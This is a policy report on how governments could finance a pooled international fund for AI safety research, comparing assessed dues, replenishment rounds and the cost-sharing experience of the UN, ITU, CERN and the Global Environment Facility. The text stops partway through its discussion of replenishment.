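# How to Finance a Pooled International Fund for AI Safety Research

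## What the fund would pay for and who has proposed one

A pooled international fund for AI safety research would be a common account that several governments pay into and a joint body uses to finance research on the risks of advanced AI. The natural contributors are countries with an AI safety institute, meaning a government body that tests advanced AI systems, or funds and conducts research on their risks. Official names vary; Britain's is called the AI Security Institute. The institutes are funded from national budgets. They exchange methods, and some take part in shared grant calls such as the British-led Alignment Project, but no formula obliges any of them to pay into a common fund. Governments that wanted one would have to agree on how to raise the money, how to divide the cost, and what to do if a large country stays out.

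### What the institutes do

Much of the institutes' technical work consists of evaluations. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) describes these as empirical tests of what a system can do and how it behaves, focused mostly on dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The institutes' other work varies considerably. In 2024 the British institute's work ranged from setting standards to awarding research grants, while the American institute mainly did evaluations, according to *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024).

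The institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and the Netherlands take part only through the EU, and China is not a member. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and in December 2025 became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, includes no budget or membership dues. A year earlier, Adan and colleagues found that the Network had no secretariat or money of its own. The British and American institutes organised and paid for the meetings, with help from departments such as the US State Department.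 The Network now has a permanent coordinator, though British taxpayers presumably fund it.

A pooled fund could never pay for some of the institutes' work. Some tests involve classified information, and Adan and colleagues suggest that governments share those methods only with countries they already exchange intelligence with. They also advise against moving companies' pre-release access to models from the national level to the Network, because the information is too sensitive and the Network has no hold over the companies. The fund could still support a large body of other work, including software for running evaluations, research on how to detect a system that acts on its own in unexpected ways, studies of whether test results predict behaviour in real use, and work on making systems more reliable. Researchers can do a fair share of this with the paid access that any customer has. Research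 into a model's inner workings requires its weights, the numbers that training produces, but an older model is often enough.

### Why countries underpay for joint research

Once researchers publish a better method for detecting a dangerous ability in an AI model, it helps every government, including those that paid nothing towards it. Economists call such a method a public good, and they call the temptation to let others pay for it the free-rider problem.

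An invented example shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose each dollar of joint research gives each of twelve countries 25 cents' worth of safety, or $3 in total. A country that pays in $10 million alone gets back $2.5 million and is $7.5 million worse off, although the twelve together receive $30 million of benefit. If all twelve pay $10 million, each receives $30 million, a net gain of $20 million. But a country that drops out while the other eleven pay still receives $27.5 million and pays nothing. If every country drops out for this reason, there is no fund.

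More generally, let *n* be the number of countries and *b* the benefit to each of them from one dollar of research. The research is worth its cost to the group whenever *n* × *b* is greater than 1, but no country has a selfish reason to pay for it alone unless *b* is greater than 1. When *b* is between 1/*n* and 1, the research goes unfunded unless the countries find a way to bind one another to contribute, and that range widens as *n* grows.

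The countries with the most at stake would presumably be the exception, since their own *b* may be high enough to make them pay regardless, but the record does not fit this very well. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had a far smaller institute in 2024 than Britain did. The model also oversimplifies by treating all the benefits as shared, when a country that does the research gains trained staff and an early look at the results.

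A project that builds AI models can quite feasibly remove the temptation to stay out by reserving the benefits for those who pay, since members can license the models and charge everyone else. Doing the same with safety research would mostly defeat the purpose, because if developers in a non-member country cannot use a safeguard, their models stay dangerous to everyone, including members. A compromise discussed since 2023 is to publish whatever bears on safety and let members own or cheaply license any by-products with commercial value, though nobody knows how much commercial value a safety fund's by-products would have.

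Curl warns that the real obstacle to an international organisation's success may be a lack of political will or a fear of leaking sensitive information, and that people too readily assume it only needs a larger budget. Even with money for researchers and computers, a fund cannot buy a company's permission to study its newest model.

### The proposals and their money

Governments usually pay for something together in one of three ways. Assessed dues are payments that members owe under an agreed formula as a condition of membership. A replenishment is a negotiation every few years in which donors pledge money for the whole coming period. A voluntary trust fund is an account held by a trustee, into which donors pay what they choose, when they choose.

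The idea of an international safety research effort dates back at least to a 2023 plan for an "AI Safety Project". The project was modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the fusion reactor that a group of countries is building in France. It would have had large computing resources, its own engineers, and agreements with AI companies for access to their models. Its likely founders were the American and British governments, some AI companies and civil society groups, and a broad membership would have followed. The plan acknowledged the free-rider problem but included no budget or rule for sharing costs. The main concerns raised in the plan were the difficulty of getting access to models and the risk of drawing safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

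Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed joint funding for three purposes: a secretariat for the Network, more ambitious working groups, and support for members that cannot afford to take part. In the short term, the institutes or other parts of government would contribute voluntarily. If the Network grew into a proper institution, a formula would set each member's contribution, perhaps based on gross domestic product (GDP). Companies and philanthropists might sponsor particular projects under stricter transparency rules.

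This order is sensible, since no government will agree to pay dues to a body that does not yet do anything. The weak point is the move from voluntary contributions to dues set by a formula. Countries used to choosing what they pay have no obvious reason to accept a formula, and those that have been paying nothing have reason to refuse one. A year after the paper appeared, the Network had a new name and a coordinator but had not announced a formula.

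Curl's primer is the most useful of these texts on financing. Curl compared the budgets of 20 international bodies and sorted them by function. A body that only builds scientific consensus might cost $5 million to $50 million a year, and one that runs joint research might cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Curl thinks research confined to the risks of AI should cost less than that, because testing and adjusting existing models takes much less computing than training new ones. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does leading research with about $30 million of computing a year.

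Curl's main demand is that an AI organisation be able to perform its core functions without any voluntary contributions. That suggests paying for the core with assessed dues and for extras, such as one-off reports, with gifts. Curl would also tie each member's dues to how much it benefits from the organisation. For joint research, the measure could be the number of researchers or papers from each country. Italians make up 16.1 percent of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3 percent, so such a rule would charge Italy more than Germany there, despite Germany's larger economy. Curl recognises that members could game the measure and would cap their payments. The rule would also make a new fund charge members more for supplying researchers, which is what it wants them to do.

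Curl also describes how the organisation could earn income itself. If member states required all leading AI companies to undergo its audits, some 45 companies paying about $200,000 each would bring in roughly $9 million a year (Curl rounds this up to $10 million). That might cover a modest secretariat but would not cover research, and the income depends on laws that nobody has passed.

The most expensive proposals are for building AI models. In *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) estimate that a European-led laboratory for trustworthy AI would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. They devote a chapter to funding, which they divide into core and variable money. The core money would come up front from the EU, member governments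 and a few private partners, because the laboratory could not hire staff or order chips without committed funds. The variable money would come from corporate sponsorship of particular programmes, licences, and renting out spare computing capacity, and they advise budgeting for it conservatively. Every member would pay, with full members paying much more than partial ones.

Two points made by Petropoulos and colleagues also apply to a far smaller fund. First, AI chips last about four years on average, so a body that buys computing needs income for longer than a normal budget year. They cite CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years. Second, a treaty organisation like CERN takes years to create, so they prefer a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body under EU law. Their example is the EU's supercomputing partnership EuroHPC, which was operating ten months after it was proposed.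 Despite this quick start, EU auditors reporting on 2023 found that EuroHPC had 36 staff and was short of its recruitment target.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, have a similar ambition for what they call bridge powers, countries with substantial AI talent and computing capacity but not enough to compete alone. Their blueprint has no funding chapter, but they suggest that members could contribute measured amounts of money, computing, data or staff, modelled on CERN's proportional contributions, and receive access and licensing rights to match. Contributions in kind would suit a safety fund too, since some governments would find it easier to lend time on a national supercomputer than to send cash abroad, though someone would have to decide how to value that time.

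Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes furthest in treating members' payments as investments (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Members would buy equity, earn returns on it and vote in proportion to their shares, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes. This addresses the free-rider problem because a country that pays nothing gets no vote, though non-members in good standing would still get some equity. A safety fund could not use this model because it has no profits to distribute.

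Most plans with detailed finances are for building AI, where members can expect a product in return. Plans for safety research offer no such product and are vague about funding. Anyone designing a safety fund will therefore have to learn from other fields, where bodies for health, climate or nuclear research have collected money from governments for decades.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

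On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal about frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. They came closest to a case for pooled funding when they told governments that countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but they did not discuss who would pay for that access. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 a day later, with neither the United States nor China among them.

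The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, together with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) instead lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society signatories, and notes that the statement remains open and is still changing. Verification is among the urgent priorities in the Dutch text and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but is missing from the Canadian copy.

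Several of the commitments would cost money, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared tools, and a public repository of evaluation results. The signatories also recognised that the Network can help make such results comparable and more accessible across regions. The declaration specifies no sum for any of this and does not require signatories to contribute. Three days later Britain and Norway went further between themselves, in the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers computing and AI security as well as international governance. Two governments can reach such an understanding quickly, but a series of bilateral deals does not solve the free-rider problem.

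Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris. Together they hold about 90 percent of the world's AI compute (the specialised computing capacity used to train and run AI models), according to figures Abecassis and colleagues gave in late 2025. The United States is a founding member of the Network, and several of the companies that signed in Paris are American, so some technical cooperation is possible even while the US government has been leaving other international bodies. China has never belonged to the Network and has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Adan and colleagues thought in 2024 that China might join the Network as an associate, or that particular Chinese research institutions might take part as observers. Either would be a modest start and would not bring in dues.

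The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20. That group of large economies includes both absent powers. An agreement could bring them in, but for now a prudent designer would assume that a fund will start without at least one of them.

### The example fund and six tests

This report uses an invented fund to compare ways of paying. The fund spends $200 million a year: $10 million on a secretariat, $110 million on research grants and $80 million on computing. It has twelve possible payers: the United States, China, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, South Korea, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. All but the United States, China and South Korea appear on the September launch list, the Dutch list of Paris signatories, or both.

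The sum is large beside what the institutes themselves have had, and small beside the plans for building models.

| Body or plan | Money | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | $10 million | one year | Curl |
| US AI safety institute, 2024 | $10 million | not stated | Curl |
| UK AI safety institute, 2024 | £100 million (about $132 million) | not stated | Curl |
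| Example fund (invented) | $200 million | one year | |
| US National AI Research Resource, estimate | $2.6 billion | six years | Curl |
| "CERN for AI", proposal | €30–35 billion | first three years | Petropoulos and colleagues |

The institute figures are two years old and Curl does not give the period they cover, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the example fund would spend more in a year than the two institutes' stated budgets combined. Its secretariat would cost as much as the whole climate panel, which relies on unpaid scientists to write its reports. Its computing budget would be two to three times what the Allen Institute spends, which is enough for serious work on existing models but far too little to train a leading one.

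A way of financing this fund has to pass six tests, and they pull against each other.

1. It must raise enough money, which here means $200 million every year, in cash or in computing time that researchers can really use.
2. The income must be predictable. A doctoral project lasts several years and so does a computing contract, and a fund that learns its budget each spring can promise neither.
3. The fund must be independent of its donors. The World Health Organization gets over 75 percent of its budget from voluntary contributions, and some observers blamed fear of losing Chinese money for its slowness in declaring the coronavirus an emergency. A fund that publishes awkward findings about one country's AI models could face the same pressure.
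4. The shares must seem fair to the people who vote the money. Twelve equal shares would be $16.7 million each, the same for Kenya as for the United States, and more than the entire 2024 budget of the American institute.
5. Governments must be able to set it up fast. A treaty that takes six years to enter into force would produce a fund for a generation of AI systems that nobody uses any more.
6. It must survive the abstention of a large payer, that is, a large country's choice not to join, not to pay, or to leave. With equal shares the absence of the United States and China would cost the example fund $33 million a year, which the other ten could cover by paying $3.3 million more each. But equal shares fail the fourth test, and under almost any formula that follows the size of economies or of AI industries, those two countries would owe far more than a sixth of the total.

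## Assessed dues: how they work and how they fail

In principle, assessed dues make a fund's income predictable and protect its independence, because every member owes a known sum each year and a government has no right to pay less when it dislikes one of the fund's findings. In practice, some members of the United Nations, the best-known body funded by dues, pay ten months late or not at all, and a new fund would run the same risk.

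### From treaty to bill

Assessed dues start with a treaty that obliges members to pay. Article 17 of the UN Charter makes contributions a condition of membership for all 193 members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* Members then adopt a budget. The UN's regular budget covers the secretariat and the main political organs. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, after committee talks that ended on 30 December 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Peacekeeping has a separate budget, whose year starts each July.

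The scale of assessments sets the percentage of the budget that each member must pay. The Assembly revises the scale every three years, using a formula based largely on national income. In 2026 the United States owes 22 percent, the ceiling for any member. China owes 20 percent, Japan 6.9 percent and Germany 5.6 percent. The American bill for the regular budget is a little over $760 million.

Bills go out around the new year and fall due about 30 days later. Whatever a government has not paid by then counts as arrears. The main penalty is losing its vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 19 of the Charter, this happens only once a member's arrears exceed two years of dues, and even then the member may get a grace period, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. If the example fund copied that rule, a member with a 22 percent share could owe $88 million,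 nearly half of what the fund spends in a year, before it lost its vote.

### Why a legal duty waits on a yearly vote

A treaty binds a state towards other states, but in most democracies only the legislature can release money from the treasury, usually for one year at a time. No other member state can force it to approve the payment.

The United States is the best-documented case. It pays most of its dues from a State Department account called Contributions to International Organizations. The administration requests an amount, Congress votes an amount, and the administration then transfers it, so payment can be held up at any of the three stages. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested about $292 million for the account, 79 percent less than the year before. The US bill for the UN's regular budget alone is more than twice that sum, and the account also has to cover NATO and the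 UN's specialised agencies. Congress can ignore such a request, as it did when the first Trump administration asked for a 25 percent cut for 2019.

But a vote in Congress does not guarantee payment either. The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). That July, Congress cancelled money it had already voted for some UN-related accounts, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). When the administration told Congress in August 2026 that it meant to pay part of the debt, some Republicans objected that it was withholding too little.

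National law can also contradict the treaty. In 1994 Congress capped American payments for UN peacekeeping at 25 percent of the total, but the UN currently charges the United States 26.15 percent. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, the difference adds about $59 million a year to what the United States owes the UN, even if Congress pays the full 25 percent.

Budget calendars also differ, with the American fiscal year beginning in October and the UN's regular budget year in January. The United States also routinely pays some of its dues about a year late, a habit that the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* traces to money withheld under President Reagan, who wanted administrative and budget reforms and eventually released the funds. In the late 1990s Senator Jesse Helms led a similar campaign that held back roughly $1 billion. The compromise that ended it in 2001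 lowered the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent. This is an awkward precedent for anyone designing a dues scheme, because the largest payer broke the rules and had its share reduced.

### The UN's cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

The UN began 2025 with $760 million in unpaid dues from earlier years. By 1 December, members still owed most of that plus another $877 million for 2025, about $1.586 billion in total, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). Only 145 of the 193 members had paid in full. To meet its September payroll, the secretariat borrowed $250 million from its Working Capital Fund, then $226.9 million from a special account, then $130 million left over from closed war crimes tribunals. Navarro's *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the organisation still nearly ran out of cash in December.

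The UN was still short of cash in 2026. In February the United States paid about $160 million of the nearly $4 billion it owed across all budgets by the UN's count, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). In May the UN's head of management, Catherine Pollard, told members that the regular budget would run out of cash in mid-August, according to a UN meeting summary. By July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, had moved the date to the end of August. The UN got through the autumn because the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September and China had by then paid its bill for the year.

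| Date | Unpaid regular-budget dues | Owed by the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $1.87 billion | $1.5 billion | The New Indian Express; United Nations |
| 30 April 2026 | nearly $2.8 billion | about $2 billion | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Autumn 2026 | $1.46 billion | $1.31 billion | The New Indian Express; Legis1 |

The April figure is high partly because many members had not yet paid that year's bill. The two autumn rows are the fairer comparison, and they show a modest improvement that depends almost entirely on one American payment. India's delegate said in October that a single country owed over 90 percent of the arrears (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, 2026). The UN says the United States owed $4.26 billion at the end of September, including peacekeeping, but Washington has said the true total is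 much lower.

China's part in the crisis is easy to miss in tables like this one because China does pay, but late. In 2025 it paid in full on 29 October. In 2026 it still owed $429 million at the end of April, and on 18 August it was not among the 129 members that had paid in full. Human Rights Watch treats these very late payments as a second cause of the crisis, alongside the American default. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Words Without Money* (2026) accuses Chinese diplomats of praising multilateralism while withholding contributions and supporting budget cuts.

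The example fund shows how much damage late payment does. Suppose the fund assessed the United States and China at their UN rates, 22 and 20 percent, and the other ten countries paid the remaining 58 percent in January. The fund spends $200 million a year, or $16.7 million a month.

- If only China is late, the fund has $160 million in hand and runs out in the third week of October, about ten days before a Chinese payment on the 29th. A small reserve covers the gap.
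- If China is late and the United States pays nothing, the fund has $116 million and runs out at the end of July. By the time the Chinese money comes it has had to borrow about $50 million, and it ends the year $44 million short.

A fund can tolerate one late payer if everyone else pays on time. The UN has had difficulty because its two largest contributors, which together are assessed 42 percent of the budget, have been unreliable in the same years.

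Until this summer, a UN accounting rule made shortfalls worse. The UN had to credit any unspent budget against its members' later bills, even for members in arrears. Suppose the fund in the second case above followed that rule and postponed $44 million of grants because it had no cash. It would owe its members $44 million in credits for money it had never received, including $9.7 million to the United States, which caused the shortfall.

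On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly approved a four-year trial of a rule under which the UN returns unspent money to members only when it is backed by cash. Without the change, the UN would have returned $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of its regular budget. Ramanathan, quoted in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), said the reform was only a temporary measure and that the real fix was for all members to pay in full. A new fund can at least write the better rule into its regulations from the start.

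In October 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed cutting $577 million (15 percent) and 2,681 posts (19 percent) from the 2026 budget, the United Nations reported at the time. Members adopted a budget $270 million below 2025's. A year later Guterres put the reduction at 3,116 posts, proposed cutting a further $40.8 million for 2027, and warned that efficiency could not make up for unstable finances, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

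Navarro, a financial controller, makes the same complaint more bluntly, and algebra supports it. If a member with share *a* does not pay, a budget of *B* has a shortfall of *a* × *B*. Cutting *B* reduces the shortfall in dollars, but it also lowers the bills of everyone who does pay, so the missing fraction is still *a*. To close the gap, the organisation has to plan to spend less than it bills. A secretariat that costs $10 million and expects 22 percent of its dues to go unpaid would have to bill $12.8 million. The members who pay reliably would reasonably ask why they were covering someone else's share.

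### Why some technical bodies fare better

Scientific and technical bodies have generally had less trouble collecting dues. Members' dues have funded CERN since the 1950s. In one of its better-known payment problems, Greece ran short of money during its debt crisis in 2011 and had to choose between paying CERN and funding its own research institutes. As Curl recounts, CERN agreed to a new payment plan that temporarily suspended Greece's fees, and Greece stayed a member. A dues scheme can absorb that kind of default if it has some reserves and the country owes only a small share of the total dues.

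American policy suggests that political defaults are also less likely at technical bodies. For 2026 the US administration proposed to end all voluntary contributions to a wide range of UN agencies, including UNICEF. But as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, the administration signalled in the same budget documents that it intended to keep funding five technical organisations, which deal with nuclear energy, civil aviation, telecommunications, chemical weapons and shipping. An intention to pay is weaker evidence than a payment, but the exception is notable from a government so hostile to the UN.

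These bodies probably differ in that a member loses something it needs when it stops paying. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, pauses technical assistance to members that do not pay their fees. Losing a General Assembly vote matters less to a large power, which has other ways of being heard. The ITU also depends less on dues, since it earned 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget from publication sales, filing fees and similar charges. Its work also gives politicians fewer reasons to object. The roughly $153 million that the United States labels "policy-based withholdings" from the UN includes money meant for the Human Rights Council and the agency that helps Palestinian refugees, and satellite filings seem unlikely to cause a similar dispute.

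An AI safety fund would fall somewhere between the two types. Its methods are technical, but a report that one country's leading model helps people build weapons would immediately be political. Curl suggests that an AI body could punish non-payment by suspending access to scientific reports, model evaluations or computing. Withholding reports or evaluations would defeat a safety fund's purpose, because everyone is safer when developers in the defaulting country can read the results. It would be better to withhold computing time and eligibility for new grants. The example fund spends $190 million a year on these, and the pressure to pay has to come from within the country, where researchers who lost access would complain to their own government.

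### Letting members choose their own class

The ITU also has an unusual system of dues that lets each member decide how much it will owe. Its treaties define a contributory unit, which is 318,000 Swiss francs for 2024 to 2027, and classes ranging from one-sixteenth of a unit to 40 units or more. The lowest classes are reserved for the poorest countries. The plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest body, meets every four years. It first sets a provisional limit on the value of the unit, so that governments know roughly what each class will cost. Each government then announces its class, and the conference settles the budget based on these choices.

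The member then owes its chosen units every year until the next conference. It pays interest if it is late and loses its vote if its arrears reach two years of dues. At each conference, a country with three or more units may normally cut its contribution by no more than 15 percent. The United States has long chosen 30 units, or about 9.5 million francs a year.

This helps politically because a finance minister defending the bill in parliament is defending a figure that the government chose. The complaint that foreigners imposed an unfair share, which has done much harm at the UN, becomes much weaker. The organisation also gets four years of reasonably firm figures, although national parliaments still vote on the money each year.

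The disadvantage is the free-rider problem. A country that expects the others to choose high classes has a reason to choose a low one. Suppose the example fund's secretariat needs $10 million and the unit is $500,000, so the twelve members have to choose 20 units between them. If they choose only 16, the fund gets $8 million and must either shrink the secretariat or raise the unit to $625,000, which penalises the countries that chose generously. At this size the problem is manageable, because a few governments that want the fund to exist can add a unit each. Raising the whole $200 million with the same unit would take 400 units, and a country that cut a 22 percent share by a quarter would save $11 million a year, more than the whole secretariat costs. A class system therefore suits a small budget much better than a large one.

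### Dues in an actual AI body

The founding treaty of one new AI organisation already provides for dues. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed it. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The signatories include China and Kenya, two of the example fund's twelve payers. The organisation's purposes are much broader than safety research and include spreading access to AI and aligning technical standards, but it is the closest thing to a test of dues in this field.

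Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the text. Article 9 allows three kinds of income. Members pay annual contributions on a scale that the organisation's Council adopts. Governments, international organisations, companies and individuals may give money or other help, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. The organisation may also earn lawful revenue from cooperative projects, which presumably means paid services.

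Oddly, the scale is based on the classes that countries already have in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts its members into ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters picked this model. It may have appealed because nearly every country already has a postal class, so the founders could sign without arguing over percentages. But this only moved the argument to the Council, which still has to decide how far to depart from the postal classes, and a country's postal class has very little to do with its stake in AI.

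The Council's voting rules matter more than usual here because it can set its members' dues. It needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum, and if it can't reach consensus, it decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and 14 votes would then be enough to set the dues of all 29. (Magliveras puts it at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.) The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Two members would then make a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could adopt the scale of dues alone. Countries that ratify later would join under whatever scale the first few had agreed. Large payers tend to dislike such arrangements, and to attract them a safety fund would probably have to require consensus on the scale, or a majority that counts money as well as members.

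The conditions on gifts are fairly loose. They require council approval and forbid gifts that distort the organisation's purposes, but they do not limit how much one donor may give. A rich government or company could in principle end up paying for most of the work while the dues stayed nominal.

Article 17 lets a member leave on at least one year's written notice, but the member still owes any debts it ran up before leaving. The debt rule is sensible but weak, because a country that has left no longer has a vote or a service to lose. The notice period is the bigger problem for research. Suppose the example fund had the same clause and had just awarded a round of three-year grants when a member with a 22 percent share gave notice. The fund could count on that member's $44 million for one more year, and would then have to find the money elsewhere or stop projects halfway. To protect its researchers,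 the fund would need a notice period as long as its grants, or a rule that a departing member pays its share of every grant awarded while it belonged. CERN's seven-year minimum comes closer to what research needs, though fewer governments would accept it for a body that does not exist yet.

### When the money could start, and how much of it should be dues

A treaty takes effect only after countries ratify it, each by its own procedure. In the United States, that requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. When Magliveras wrote about it in 2026, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. Parliaments have more to argue about in that convention than they would in a research fund, because it regulates how governments and companies use AI, but its slow progress is discouraging for a field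 that moves this fast.

On an optimistic timetable, the example fund's twelve governments might sign a treaty at the end of 2027. If most of them had to ratify it, and that took two years, it would enter into force around the end of 2029. The members would still have to adopt a budget and take it through their parliaments, so the first dues would arrive in 2030 at the earliest, and researchers would receive grants later than that.

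A low threshold like the one in the Shanghai agreement could save a year or more, but it would produce a legal body without much money. If three of the twelve countries had ratified and each paid an equal twelfth, the fund would collect $50 million of its $200 million. If the three had to cover everything, each would owe $66.7 million, which would give countries a good reason to let others ratify first. A better trigger would require both a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of the dues, for example six ratifications from members that together owe at least 60 percent.

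Dues would be much smaller if they covered only the $10 million secretariat. Twelve equal shares would be about $833,000 each. At UN percentages, the United States would owe $2.2 million and China $2 million, and if neither paid, the other ten members could cover the gap with an extra $420,000 each. Three early ratifiers could fund the whole secretariat for $3.3 million each. Rich countries could easily afford any of these sums, but Kenya would need a much lower share.

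The secretariat is also the right part of the budget to protect, because its staff would help select projects and publish results, and they should not have to worry that an angry donor will stop their salaries. It is doubtful that protecting the secretariat alone would satisfy Curl's rule that core functions should survive the loss of all voluntary money. A research fund's core function is surely research, and a secretariat with no grants to give would have little purpose. The fund would depend on other money for 95 percent of its budget, the same proportion as at the International Organization for Migration, which Curl cites as an extreme case of dependence on voluntary contributions.

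Even so, dues for the whole $200 million would be worse. Every grant and computing contract would depend on a dozen yearly votes, and a treaty requiring payments that large would be much harder to ratify. It would be more sensible to charge dues only for the secretariat, and to start before the treaty is ready. Governments could agree on shares in a memorandum of understanding, which usually needs no ratification, and turn it into a treaty later if they still want one. They would give up less than it seems, because each parliament votes on the money every year in either case. A treaty would add a formal debt when a country does not pay, but the UN's experience suggests that a large country can leave such a debt unpaid for a long time.

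Keeping dues small does not fully protect the fund either. The sums the United States has withheld from the UN include $10.6 million for the Human Rights Council, almost exactly what the example fund's secretariat would cost in a year. The United States can easily afford that amount but objects to what the money funds. If one of the fund's reports caused similar offence, the secretariat would need a reserve to keep operating while the fund's members argued. Half a year's costs, or $5 million collected once at the start, would cover the loss of the two largest payers' dues for a little over a year.

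## Replenishment rounds: pledges for several years at a time

If dues pay only for the secretariat, the example fund still needs $190 million a year for grants and computing. International funds usually raise sums like that in replenishment rounds that cover three or four years. Governments have mostly paid what they signed for, and more reliably than they pay their UN dues, though Britain showed in 2026 that a signed agreement is not entirely safe. Funds tend to lose more before anyone signs, when donors pledge much less than the fund asked for or cancel a pledge.

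### One round from start to finish

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in developing countries, holds a round every four years. The World Bank looks after the money as trustee. The latest round covers July 2026 to June 2030, and donors first met to discuss it in May 2025.

The GEF secretariat begins by estimating what the fund needs. It drafted programmes of three sizes, and a financing paper, GEF (2025), set out how to pay for each. The middle one would cost $5.33 billion, the same as the previous round. Donors would have to give $3.85 billion of that, and the rest would come from investment income, repayments and $854 million carried over from earlier rounds. About $271 million of the carry-over was money that governments had promised but not paid. The GEF counts unpaid pledges towards its target in the hope that demand for projects will push donors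 to pay, but its council approves projects only with money the trustee already has.

Donors agree on a target at their third meeting. The trustee then talks to each donor separately about its burden share (its part of the total cost). Donors start from their shares in the previous round and can add to them (GEF 2025). To take part in the talks, a government has to contribute at least 4.5 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about $6 million. Donors make their pledges at the fourth and last meeting.

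A pledge becomes a legal obligation when the government deposits an instrument of commitment, the GEF's version of a signed contribution agreement. A government whose legislature has not yet approved the money can commit to part of the sum and promise its best efforts to obtain the rest. Under the draft resolution that GEF (2025) prepared for the round, the replenishment takes effect once donors responsible for 60 percent of the money have deposited their instruments. To avoid a gap in funding, the trustee can start using a quarter of each signed contribution once the signatories account for 20 percent of the total.

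Payment is due in four equal instalments, one every November. Donors can pay in cash or with a promissory note, a written promise to pay on demand that earns no interest. The GEF treats a note as payment and can approve projects against it, but the trustee cashes the notes over ten years. On the standard schedule, only 37 percent of the money becomes cash during the four-year round.

Finance ministries like this arrangement, and it does little harm to environmental projects that take years, but it would suit AI research badly. If the example fund raised $480 million entirely in notes and cashed them on the GEF's schedule, it would have $178 million after four years, less than it plans to spend in a single year.

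A donor that misses an instalment gets a reminder after 30 days. If it still has not paid a month before the next council meeting, the responsible minister has to explain the delay in writing. There is no fine, but most donors pay. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office found that, a few months after each of the first four rounds ended, between 1.1 and 4.3 percent of all the money pledged up to then was still unpaid. In October 2025 the United States owed $238 million of the $240 million in arrears, including $88 million from a round that ended in 2002.

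### How one default can spread

Many European donors and Japan used to make part of their GEF contribution conditional on the largest donors paying theirs. They could withhold a proportionate part of their own money if a large donor fell behind, under what the GEF called the pro rata right. Such a condition lets a finance minister assure parliament that the country will not have to cover for another donor. A large donor also knows that its default would cost the fund more than its own share.

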